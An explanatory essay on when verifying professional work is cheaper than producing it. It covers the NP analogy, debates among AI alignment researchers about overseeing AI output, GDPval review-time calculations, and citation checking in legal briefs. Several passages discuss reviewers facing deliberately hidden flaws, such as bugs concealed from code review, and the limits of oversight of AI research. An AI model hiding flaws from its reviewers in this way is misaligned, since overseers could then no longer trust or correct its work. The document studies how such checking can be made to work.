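# Which professional tasks are easier to verify than to perform

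## What it means to check work, and when checking is cheaper than doing it

Checking, or verification, means establishing whether a finished piece of work is good enough to use. Professions have long depended on it. Partners in law firms read what their juniors write, auditors go through company accounts, and engineers check each other's calculations. The need has become more pressing because AI systems produce drafts, analyses and code faster than people can read them. People who rely on this work usually assume that a person can check an answer with less effort than it takes to produce one. That is plainly true for some tasks but doubtful for others.

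A lawyer can check whether a court decision cited in a draft brief exists by looking it up in a case law database. This takes a minute or two and gives an answer that any colleague would accept. By contrast, a doctor checking whether an overactive thyroid explains a patient's tiredness and weight loss has to review the history, examination and test results, consider other conditions that could produce the same findings, and perhaps order more tests. This repeats most of the work of making the diagnosis, and sometimes only the later course of the illness shows whether the diagnosis was right.

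### Terms

Performing a task, which AI researchers often call generation, means producing the work from the request and its source material, as when a lawyer writes a brief from the client's facts and the case law. Checking starts from the finished work, as when a partner reads that brief before it goes to the court. The *checking ratio* is the time a competent person needs to check a piece of work, divided by the time the same person would need to do it. If a contract takes ten hours to draft and two to check, the ratio is 0.2. At a ratio of 1, the checker saves no time over writing the contract. A ratio below 1 does not guarantee that the checker saves time, because someone still has to fix any problems the checker finds. *Review time*, the measured time an expert spends assessing a piece of work, does not include those repairs.

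An *error of commission* is something wrong in the work, such as a false figure in a set of accounts. An *error of omission* is something missing that should be there, such as an allergy that a medical note fails to mention. Omissions tend to take more work to find. A checker can catch the false figure by comparing each line of the accounts with its source, but no line of the note points to the missing allergy. To find it, the checker has to return to the patient's record and work out what the note should have contained, which is a good part of writing the note. An *escaped defect* is an error of either kind that is still in the work when it goes into use.

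One way to check work is *reperformance*, which means doing it again independently and comparing the results. For example, a second accountant recalculates the year's depreciation from the list of assets and sees whether the totals agree. Because this repeats the work, its checking ratio is about 1. A *sampling check* inspects a random part of the work to estimate the overall error rate. A reviewer who opens 200 of 10,000 sorted documents and finds 6 in the wrong pile can estimate that about 3 percent, or 300 documents, are wrong, without knowing where the rest of them are. Checking often takes the least effort when there is a *specification*, a statement of what the work must achieve that is precise enough to test against, such as "the program returns the same names in alphabetical order".

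People may apply any checking method badly. *Over-trust*, or automation bias, means checking a machine's output less than its actual error rate warrants, or accepting the output despite having evidence against it. For example, a clerk might notice that an automatic translation contradicts the original and approve it anyway.

### Where the intuition comes from

The belief that checking is easier than doing has a basis in computer science. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For numbers of six hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but the published methods for finding the factors on an ordinary computer are impractically slow.

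The class of problems called *NP* generalises this pattern. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For the question "does this number have a factor between 2 and 100?", the evidence is the factor. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P = NP problem, as Cook (2024) summarises it in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, is the open question of whether quick checking always implies quick solving. Most researchers believe that it does not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Incompleteness ex machina*, put his confidence at about 98 percent.

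Very little of this applies to a diagnosis or a legal strategy. For a problem to be in NP, there must be a written procedure that takes the problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution succeeds. Much professional work has no such procedure. A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by the shopper's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a procedure that accepts exactly that refrigerator. Another commenter replied that the shopper has not posed a mathematical problem at all, so the obstacle is not a lack of computing power, and results about the difficulty of mathematical problems do not apply.

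Even where a written test exists, the definition of NP guarantees evidence that can be checked quickly only for a "yes" answer. A lawyer can prove that an unfavourable precedent exists by producing it, but has to search to show that there is none, and a colleague who doubts the result has to search again. Checking that a piece of work omits nothing requires the same kind of search. Polynomial time also describes how checking time grows with the size of the problem, so it does not determine whether a particular ten-page memo takes ten minutes or two hours to check.

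### Leike and Wei: how often checking is easier

The broader claim has to rest on examples, and AI researchers have offered many. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about overseeing AI systems whose work people struggle to judge, Jan Leike (2023) said that evaluation is easier than generation as a general principle. He noted that spectators can see who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and that customers can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. His main example was software. People are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI system identifies the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug with far less effort than finding it would have taken. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike applied the principle to research on AI alignment, the effort to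 make AI systems act as people intend. If AI systems generate most of that research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, which he claimed is much easier.

Leike allowed for exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a signature is one's own. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, because they are very hard to forge without the secret key and anyone can verify them. Leike was also unsure that anyone has a good system for recognising good economic policy.

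Leike also proposed a way to measure how well evaluators find flaws. Experimenters plant a subtle flaw in a real answer and show evaluators, at random, either the original or the flawed version. Because the experimenters know where the flaw is, they can count how often people find it, with and without help. In an experiment on summaries of texts, evaluators found more flaws when they had critiques written by an AI system. Leike conceded that the flaws people had planted may have been easy to find. The result supports the part of his claim about confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out. It gives weaker support to the idea that a checker can tell when no flaws remain, and Leike said that a person working with a bug-finding system might still miss some.

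The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorted tasks by how the two costs compare:

| Checking compared with doing | Wei's examples |
| --- | --- |
| Much quicker | A sudoku; whether a large website works; an answer that took a search through hundreds of web pages |
| About the same | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs |
| Much slower | The factual statements in an essay; whether a new diet is good for people |

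Some of these examples are harder to check, or take more work to do properly, than they first appear. A layperson can see in minutes that a website loads and shows photographs, but not that it stores passwords safely, so the quick check covers only part of what the owner needs. With the essay, it is unclear what counts as doing the work. A writer who makes forty factual statements without looking any of them up finishes quickly because the hard part is still undone. Checking the essay probably takes no more work than writing an accurate one. Similarly, thinking of a diet of only bison and broccoli is a small part of establishing that anyone should follow it.

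Wei observes that preparation can make checking easier relative to doing the task. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a good test suite (a set of test cases) checks any submission quickly. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps less with checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", because a name that is not on the list still needs looking up. Preparation also takes time. If it takes *K* hours and each check then takes *c* hours, the average time per answer over *n* answers is *c* + *K*/*n* hours. Spending 20 hours on a test suite is not worthwhile for a single program that takes 10 hours to write, but over 100 submissions the suite adds only 12 minutes to each.

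Wei also concluded that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he named verifier's law. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is and when checks take seconds, handle many answers at once, closely track real quality and rank answers by how good they are. If he is right, AI systems improve fastest at work that machines can already check, and the checking left to people is disproportionately difficult.

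### Wentworth's counter-argument and the replies

Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, denies that checking is easier than doing as a general principle. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people who cite NP have picked their examples from a class defined by easy checking, so they can conclude only that checking is easier than doing where checking is easy. His counterexample is a program that *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

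Wentworth gives the everyday example of a company that hires a contractor to build part of an app and gets back a large chunk of code. The company then has to check that the code does what it wants and has no security holes. In principle it could write a formal specification and have a computer prove that the code meets it, but Wentworth expects that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Checking can also be harder because the contractor may have used techniques the checker doesn't understand, which people who write their own code can avoid.

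One commenter answered that the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from ordinary experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The halting example depends on having to judge every case, including awkward ones. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one where it is obvious.

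Another commenter in the thread went further and said that "verify" properly means checking a proof, so whoever supplies the program must also supply an argument that it halts, and the customer may return any argument that is too hard to follow. A third commenter suggested numbers that are the product of exactly two primes as a better example for Wentworth's side. Such a number is easy to make by multiplying two primes, but recognising a large one generally means factoring it. The example shows how much a supplied proof can matter, because the check becomes quick if the maker also hands over the two primes. The professional equivalent is to ask for page references and working papers along with the conclusion.

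One reply pointed out that when the question is fixed and the choice of what counts as proof is open, checking cannot be harder than solving, because the checker can always repeat the solver's method. This reperformance keeps the checking ratio from rising much above 1 wherever there is a single right answer. It is less useful for a legal strategy, where two competent people may reach different but equally acceptable results, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong.

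Someone in the thread objected that checking is harder when another person is trying to deceive the checker, who must then be ready for any input, including one designed to look fine. Reviewing a paper is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything; if a missed error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The first commenter replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching problems. An attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to watch every place, but once somebody points out the weakness, confirming it is usually easy. Another reader rightly objected that fixing problems as people report them never provides assurance that none are left.

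In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. In practice, checkers do both. An employer's code review may catch every innocent mistake and still miss bugs that an employee is deliberately hiding. The review is adequate if the employer has good grounds to think that the employee isn't hiding anything. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors is one of the rare checks that work no matter who supplied the answer. Carlsmith notes that evidence about the process may be harder to get for AI systems than for human colleagues, in which case checkers have to rely more on checking the output.

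Wentworth argues that checks can miss problems even when nobody is being deceptive. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he contrasts his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he describes sitting at a desk for hours before noticing that his neck was sore from an awkwardly angled screen, which he had adjusted to without thinking. Buyers judge chairs and desks by the properties they know to look for, so makers have little reason to improve the others. Commenters objected that he was refuting the claim that verification is easy, when the claim at issue was that it is easier than generation. Noticing that a chair is uncomfortable, they said, is still far less work than building a better one. Wentworth replied that some properties are always easy to check, but they seldom include all the ones that matter, and a single hidden property can ruin the result.

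Wentworth shows that checking is not guaranteed to be easy, and that a check which covers the visible properties can pass work that is bad in other ways. His critics show that people who delegate work have more freedom than the halting problem suggests, because they can demand evidence and refuse anything they cannot follow. But refusing leaves them without the work, and it protects only checkers who know they are unsure, not a reader who is wrongly satisfied by a fluent, well-referenced memo.

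Beyond these general points, whether checking is easier than doing depends mostly on the particular task. It depends first on what the check establishes. Looking up a court decision shows that it exists, but not whether it supports the argument. It also depends on how much effort the check takes compared with doing the work, including any preparation and the evidence the producer has to supply. Finally, it depends on who can do the check. A clerk can look up the court decision, but checking the thyroid diagnosis requires another doctor. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if the job were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the merits in front of them.

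## Measured review time across 44 occupations

Estimating a checking ratio requires timing both the work and the check. OpenAI researchers collected both timings for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI systems with professionals on office tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. They mainly wanted to find out how good the AI systems' work was, but they also recorded how long experts took to judge it.

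### How the researchers timed the work

The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and drew on work from their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. In an example on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs printable instructions for making reservations, based on one document that lists the steps and another with screenshots. The full test has 1,320 tasks, and the timing analysis uses 220 of them, five from each occupation.

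The experts reported how long their tasks take, and other members of the same occupation reviewed the figures and corrected errors. The average reported time was 404 minutes, a little under seven hours. Software logged how long graders spent the first time they assessed work on a given task. This averaged 109 minutes, which gives a checking ratio of about 0.27. At the median US wage for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the review $86.

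The review time is more reliable than the work time, because people often misjudge how long their own work takes. If the experts overstated their times by a quarter, the true ratio of review time to work time would be 0.34. A table in the paper also gives the average work time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours (569 minutes) rather than 404 minutes, which would make the ratio 0.19. Review probably took between a fifth and a third as long as the work.

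### When it pays to try a model first

The ratio of 0.27 leaves out the time spent replacing drafts that are not good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft fails. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the task, and *w* the share of drafts that the expert accepts. The expert waits for the model and reviews the draft every time, and also does the task in the remaining share of cases, 1 − *w*. The expected time is therefore

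*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

For *w*, the researchers used the share of the model's drafts that graders preferred to the human expert's work. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred 39 percent of its drafts. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. GPT-4o, an older model, took 1.2 minutes, but graders preferred 12.5 percent of its drafts. The expected time is 1.2 + 109 + 0.875 × 404, or 464 minutes, so an expert who tried GPT-4o first would have been 0.87 times as fast and lost an hour per task.

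| Model | Share of drafts accepted | Expected minutes per task | Speed relative to an expert working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12 |

These gains are far smaller than the figure that drew attention when the study came out. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, a comparison that counts only the model's own time. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times as fast as the experts, but reviewing the drafts and replacing the bad ones used up nearly all of that speed advantage.

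Trying the model first saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. With GPT-5's times, this break-even rate is 113.5/404, or about 28 percent. Because the model is so quick, the break-even rate is almost the same as the checking ratio. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time is therefore worth trying on a task with a ratio of 0.1, while one that succeeds 75 percent of the time takes more of the expert's time than it saves on a task with a ratio of 0.8.

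Review also limits how much a better model can help. Even if the expert accepted every draft, the expected time would be 113.5 minutes, a speedup of at most 3.6 times. A model that answered instantly would raise that limit only to 3.7. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, where the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

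An expert can also ask for another draft after each failure. If every draft has the same chance *w* of success, the expert needs 1/*w* attempts on average, and the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. With GPT-5, this is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, the task takes more than twice as long as working alone. The break-even success rate stays at 28 percent. The constant success rate is a weak assumption. If a model always succeeds at some tasks and never at others, a second attempt at a failed task only adds another review. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues note that professionals improve their requests after seeing what went wrong and review later drafts faster.

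Both versions of the method assume that a rejected draft is worthless, but in practice an accountant who finds a wrong tax rate in an otherwise sound spreadsheet corrects the rate. Lijo therefore treats the time needed to fix a failed draft as unknown, anywhere from zero to the full 404 minutes, and concludes that GPT-5's speed-up is between 1.12 and 3.56. If fixing a failed draft takes half as long as doing the task, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.7. There is no break-even rate as long as repairs take less than 72 percent of the time needed to do the task, because an expert then saves time even if every draft needs repair.

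### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* put that model's rate at 70.9 percent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gave 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that test, but that gain alone is not enough to calculate a speed-up.

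The newer rates count ties as well as wins, while the formula in the 2025 paper defines *w* as the share of drafts that graders rated better than the expert's. The difference seems to have been small for the 2025 models. Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* (2025) gave rates including ties of 13.7 percent for GPT-4o and 40.6 percent for GPT-5 at its high setting, both less than two points above the paper's figures. A later table in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8 percent with ties, slightly below the paper's rate, which supposedly excludes ties, so the labels may not be consistent. Counting ties still makes sense for this purpose, because an expert has no reason to redo a draft as good as the expert's own work would have been.

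Newer models may also take longer. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as professionals, which implies up to 37 minutes per task, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5. The table below applies the formula to both times, keeping the 2025 figures of 109 minutes for review and 404 for the expert's work. The speed-ups are calculated, not measured by timing people using these models.

| Model | Wins or ties | Speed-up if the model takes 4.5 minutes | Speed-up if it takes 37 minutes |
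| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 | 2.0 |

An expert who does other work while the model runs loses even less time than the first of these columns implies. On these figures, trying a model first used to be barely worthwhile and now saves about half of the expert's time.

Review now takes more of the expert's time than any other step. With GPT-5.5 and the shorter model time, it accounts for 109 of the about 175 minutes the expert spends per task. A model whose drafts never failed would raise the speed-up from 2.3 to 3.6, while keeping GPT-5.5 and halving the review time would raise it to 3.4. For work like this, making drafts easier to check is now about as valuable as making them better.

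### What the graders were doing

Deciding whether to use a draft could take an expert much less than the 109 minutes that all of these calculations assume. The graders received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and wrote detailed reasons for the ranking. An employee who asked for a memo already knows the background, has only one draft to read and does not have to explain the decision in writing.

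But the graders also had advantages that an ordinary checker lacks. They could compare the model's draft with the human expert's version, which made a missing section easier to notice. They only had to decide which piece of work was better, and they could often do that without tracing each number to its source. None of them had to sign the result or answer for it to a client.

These results depend heavily on the review time. If approving a single draft takes half as long as the grading did, the break-even rate falls to about 15 percent and the maximum speed-up rises to 6.8. If a review thorough enough to stake a professional licence on takes twice as long as the grading, the break-even rate is 55 percent and the maximum speed-up is 1.8. At that review time, using GPT-5 would slow the expert down, and using GPT-5.5 would make the expert about 1.4 times as fast.

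Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also leaves out review of the human's work. Checking AI work adds less time at a firm that already checks everything. A partner in a law firm, for example, would read an associate's memo before it went out whether or not a model had drafted it. If human work also needs 109 minutes of review, doing the task without AI takes 513 minutes, the break-even rate falls to about 22 percent, and GPT-5's speed-up becomes 1.2.

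The formula does not count the time someone spends writing the request. The experts' requests were unusually complete, and reviewers rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files. GPT-5 saves the expert only 44 minutes per task, so the saving disappears if the expert spends 45 minutes on a request they would not otherwise have written.

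### Errors that get past the reviewer

The formula assumes that every draft an expert accepts is good and every draft an expert rejects is bad. Lijo objects that any review of limited length misses something, and that the study did not measure how many errors would remain after review. The graders' disagreements suggest that their mistakes were common. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 71 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if two people picked winners by tossing coins.

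Part of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders also judged style and layout. But suppose one piece of work in each pair is truly better, there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the better piece with probability *p*. Two graders then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.71 when *p* is about 0.82. Graders preferred 39 of every 100 GPT-5 drafts to the human's work, and on these assumptions about 12 of those 39 were actually worse.

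When the researchers showed new experts a set of GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human's work, about 23 percent of the new ratings favoured GPT-5, close to the 24 percent this simple model predicts. The match does not prove that one piece of work was always objectively better, but it suggests that a single expert's verdict is wrong often enough to matter. Agreement was also highest for the weakest AI systems, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, they produce fewer bad drafts, but reviewers may have more trouble recognising the remaining ones.

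The new experts also rated how serious the failures were and considered about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the draft was usable but the human's was better. If an expert needs only a usable draft, the subpar drafts and those that the new experts preferred also count as accepted. This raises GPT-5's accepted share from 39 to about 82 percent and the speed-up from 1.12 to about 2.2. The model then saves more than half of the expert's time, compared with 11 percent when the draft must be as good as the expert's own work. Many internal documents only have to meet the lower standard.

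About 3 percent of the failures were catastrophic, a category that covered wrong diagnoses, insults to customers, and advice that would lead to fraud or physical harm. That is about 18 of every 1,000 GPT-5 drafts. If reviewers caught nine in ten of them, about two would still reach someone who relied on them. Using GPT-5 saves about 730 hours over 1,000 tasks, so the saving would disappear if each missed error did damage worth more than about 400 hours of an expert's time. A wrong diagnosis could easily do that much. Patwardhan and colleagues list the damage from catastrophic mistakes as a limitation of their analysis. How long a reviewer should look for such errors depends on how much damage they do as well as how often they occur.

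In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons by the type of fault they noticed. Graders noted missing content in 5.4 percent of all GPT-5 samples, broken formatting in 5.1 percent, and factual errors in only 2.2 percent. Factual errors may have been rare, or graders may have missed them, since a reader can see a missing section or a garbled page at once but has to look up a plausible wrong figure to catch it. The software timed the graders but didn't record what they looked up, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

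### What the averages hide

The researchers published acceptance rates by occupation but only an overall average for review time. The break-even rate depends on each task's checking ratio. If lawyers need half as long to check a brief as to write it, they need a much better model to break even than designers who can judge a slide at a glance. Neither group can work out its own ratio from the 0.27 average.

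Acceptance rates varied by sector, occupation and file type. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the best models nearly matched the experts in 2025, while in some other sectors every model had a low rate. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human software developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 48 percent on PowerPoint presentations but 14 percent on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22 percent. Both plain-text rates are below the 28 percent break-even rate. If plain text took average times to write and review, trying either model first would have lost time, even though GPT-5 saved time across all tasks.

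The formula also treats failures as equally likely on short and long tasks, because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average task time. But the models did best on tasks of up to two hours and did steadily worse as tasks grew longer. For example, if a model has a 40 percent chance of failing a one-hour task and an 80 percent chance of failing a 19-hour task, the average task time is 10 hours and the average failure rate is 60 percent. The formula therefore expects 6 hours of redoing per task, but the correct figure is 7.8 hours because the long task fails more often. GPT-5's small gain disappears if the tasks it fails take 476 minutes on average instead of 404.

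Half of the study's 220 tasks take five hours or less, but the longest takes 100 hours, so a few long tasks can dominate the average. The 0.27 ratio of checking time to task time may therefore not hold for a professional whose tasks mostly take two hours. The ratio may well be higher for short tasks, because reading the request and the reference files takes some time however short the task is.

The test also leaves out physical tasks and tasks that depend on confidential personal information, specialised software, conversations with other people or extensive unwritten knowledge. Some of this work would be hard for an outsider to check. For example, someone who was not at a negotiation cannot tell from the written summary whether it omits a concession the other side made.

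### A timed study of damage reports

GDPval uses review times in a formula, but nobody in the study used a model's draft to finish a task. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) timed a professional who did. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities in Germany. It drafts sections with a small language model, compares them with the source material, and flags details that the sources do not support or that the draft leaves out.

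A sworn expert witness who had helped develop the system wrote three reports with it and three without, on cases of similar scope. With the system, writing time fell by 50 percent and time spent searching old reports and databases fell by 33 percent, while final review time doubled. Total time fell by 30 percent. This total excludes inspections and telephone calls, which the system did not affect, so the percentage saved on a whole assessment would be smaller.

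Assuming writing, research and final review made up all of the measured time, the reported changes can add up to a 30 percent saving only if final review took no more than about 13 percent of the time without the system. Doubling the review time therefore added at most about 13 percent of the original total, while faster writing and research saved considerably more. Reviewing a report with the system took at most about 27 percent as long as producing the whole report without it. GDPval's average ratio is the same, but the figure here is only an upper limit.

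The expert spent longer on review even though the software had already checked for errors. In separate tests with planted errors, the software found 83 percent of false details such as dates and serial numbers, 72 percent of false statements, and 65 percent of missing statements. A checker who relied on the flags alone would miss about a third of the omissions, so the expert still had to read the whole report, including the unflagged parts.

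Six reports by one person are too few to give a reliable estimate of the saving, and someone who helped to build a tool may use it better than a newcomer. Sigloch and Benzmüller also did not test whether the expert came to trust the drafts too much. The study is still useful alongside GDPval because it records the expert repairing drafts and finishing the reports. It supports the view that a flawed draft is often worth keeping, which the rule of discarding every rejected draft doesn't account for.

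### What workers report

A survey can cover many more workplaces than a timing study, but it depends on people's estimates of their own time. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) described a study by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. Most workers reported that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40 percent of the saved time went on rewriting, checking facts and correcting errors. At that rate, a worker who saves five hours before rework keeps about three.

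The 40 percent figure compares the time spent on both checking and repairs with the time saved, not with the time needed to do the work. The GDPval formula can be used to calculate a roughly comparable share. With GPT-5, reviewing drafts and redoing failed tasks uses up about 89 percent of the time the model saves by producing the draft. With GPT-5.5, the share is about 43 percent, which is close to what the workers reported. This may be a coincidence, since the workers were probably using many different tools on shorter and more familiar tasks.

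Workers' estimates of time saved can also be badly wrong. Lijo cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Workday also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells products to companies that are deciding how to use AI. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers notice the burden of checking and fixing AI output, but the logged times are a better guide to its size. Neither source shows how many errors remain after checking.

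## Checking citations in court filings

A brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, supports its legal claims by citing earlier decisions. Checking those citations involves several separate questions, some of which take a minute and others hours of a lawyer's time. A single checking ratio for the whole job would hide these differences. Researchers have planted errors in real legal documents and counted how many a checker misses, which the GDPval study did not do.

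### Six checks on one citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests software on citations from real appeals. In one example, a brief cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223, 1224 (D.C. Cir. 2004), for the claim that people can sue members of the US Parole Commission for violating their rights when the members act under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. According to the citation, the decision starts on page 1223 of volume 370 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and support for the claim should be on page 1224. The brackets give the court and the year. The researchers had changed the page number and part of the claim, so they knew what a checker ought to find.

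The easiest thing to check is whether a cited case exists. Anyone can type "370 F.3d 1223" into the free Citation Lookup on CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, and open the decision within a minute. Finding the decision proves that the case exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10 percent. Most of these used the internal numbering of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases. Someone who finds no match therefore has to search a paid database, and even that may leave doubt. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the judge asked the clerk of another court to confirm that the clerk's court had never decided a case the lawyers had cited.

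The same lookup shows whether the name and the reference belong together, as they do for *Fletcher*. In one document that ChatGPT drafted for the researchers, a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* had the reference 995 F.2d 348, which belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker who confirms only that the reference leads to a real decision will miss the mismatch. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that both Westlaw and Lexis had occasionally made a similar mistake, linking a fake case to the real one at the same reference.

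Checking a quotation takes a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but attributed to it a statement about lawyers' duty to supervise that appears nowhere in the decision. The brief paraphrases *Fletcher*, so there is no quotation to search for. A layperson can do all of these checks if the decision is available for free.

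Someone has to read the cited page to find out whether it supports the claim. Page 1224 does not support the claim about *Fletcher*, so the checker has to find the passage that discusses the commission. In the original brief, the members' power came from the D.C. Revitalization Act, which put the commission in charge of the District's parolees, not from the Eighth Amendment. The altered claim names the right officials and reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A layperson might well accept it, but a lawyer who read the decision should notice the problem. Even finding the page can be difficult in free copies. About 20 percent of the decisions the software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

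A real decision that supports the claim may no longer be good law. The brief's full citation includes the fact that the court vacated, or set aside, the *Fletcher* judgment on rehearing (391 F.3d 250). Without that information, the checker would have needed a citator, a database that records how later courts treated each decision. Citators require paid subscriptions, though Free Law Project is building a free one (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). According to the brief, the court set the judgment aside "on other grounds". A lawyer has to read the later decision to check this and to see whether the point about suing commission members survived.

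Checking whether the brief left out a contrary decision it should have mentioned takes the most work. A citator lists later decisions that cite *Fletcher*, but a damaging decision may never cite it, so the checker has to research the question afresh, as with other errors of omission. American ethics rules require lawyers to disclose directly adverse decisions from controlling courts if they know of them, but a lawyer who never searched may not know of any. In practice, the opposing lawyer often does this check, and has the strongest motive to find what is missing.

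Hicks describes a related omission. When the legal software company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes left out good arguments from the client's earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice the omission.

There appear to be no published measurements of how long these checks take or what lawyers bill for them. Verma states that the study did not measure the cost of auditing citations. The ranking by cost given here is therefore based on what each check requires.

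### How many errors software catches

Liu and colleagues built their test from 1,000 excerpts of real appellate briefs, half of them with planted errors, and 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. They checked the 300 statements by hand and found only 42 correct. They sorted the errors into five types, based on mistakes that courts had described. GPT-5 then worked as an agent, meaning it could search CourtListener and the web and read decisions before answering.

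| Type of error | Example | Share GPT-5 caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case does not exist | A reference to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that nobody publishes | 100% |
| Name and reference do not match | *Boone v. Vinson* at the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | "resides within" instead of "falls within" | 95.2% |
| Misstated content | The Eighth Amendment as the basis for *Fletcher* | 83.2% |

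The agent's perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates how well it would detect fake citations in real filings. The researchers made these citations by inventing series of law reports, which guaranteed that the cases were false but also made them easy to recognise. But the citation for the fake decision in *Mata* referred to a real volume of a real series. The agent scored low on wrong pages partly because free copies were missing page numbers, so access to a paid database might raise that score.

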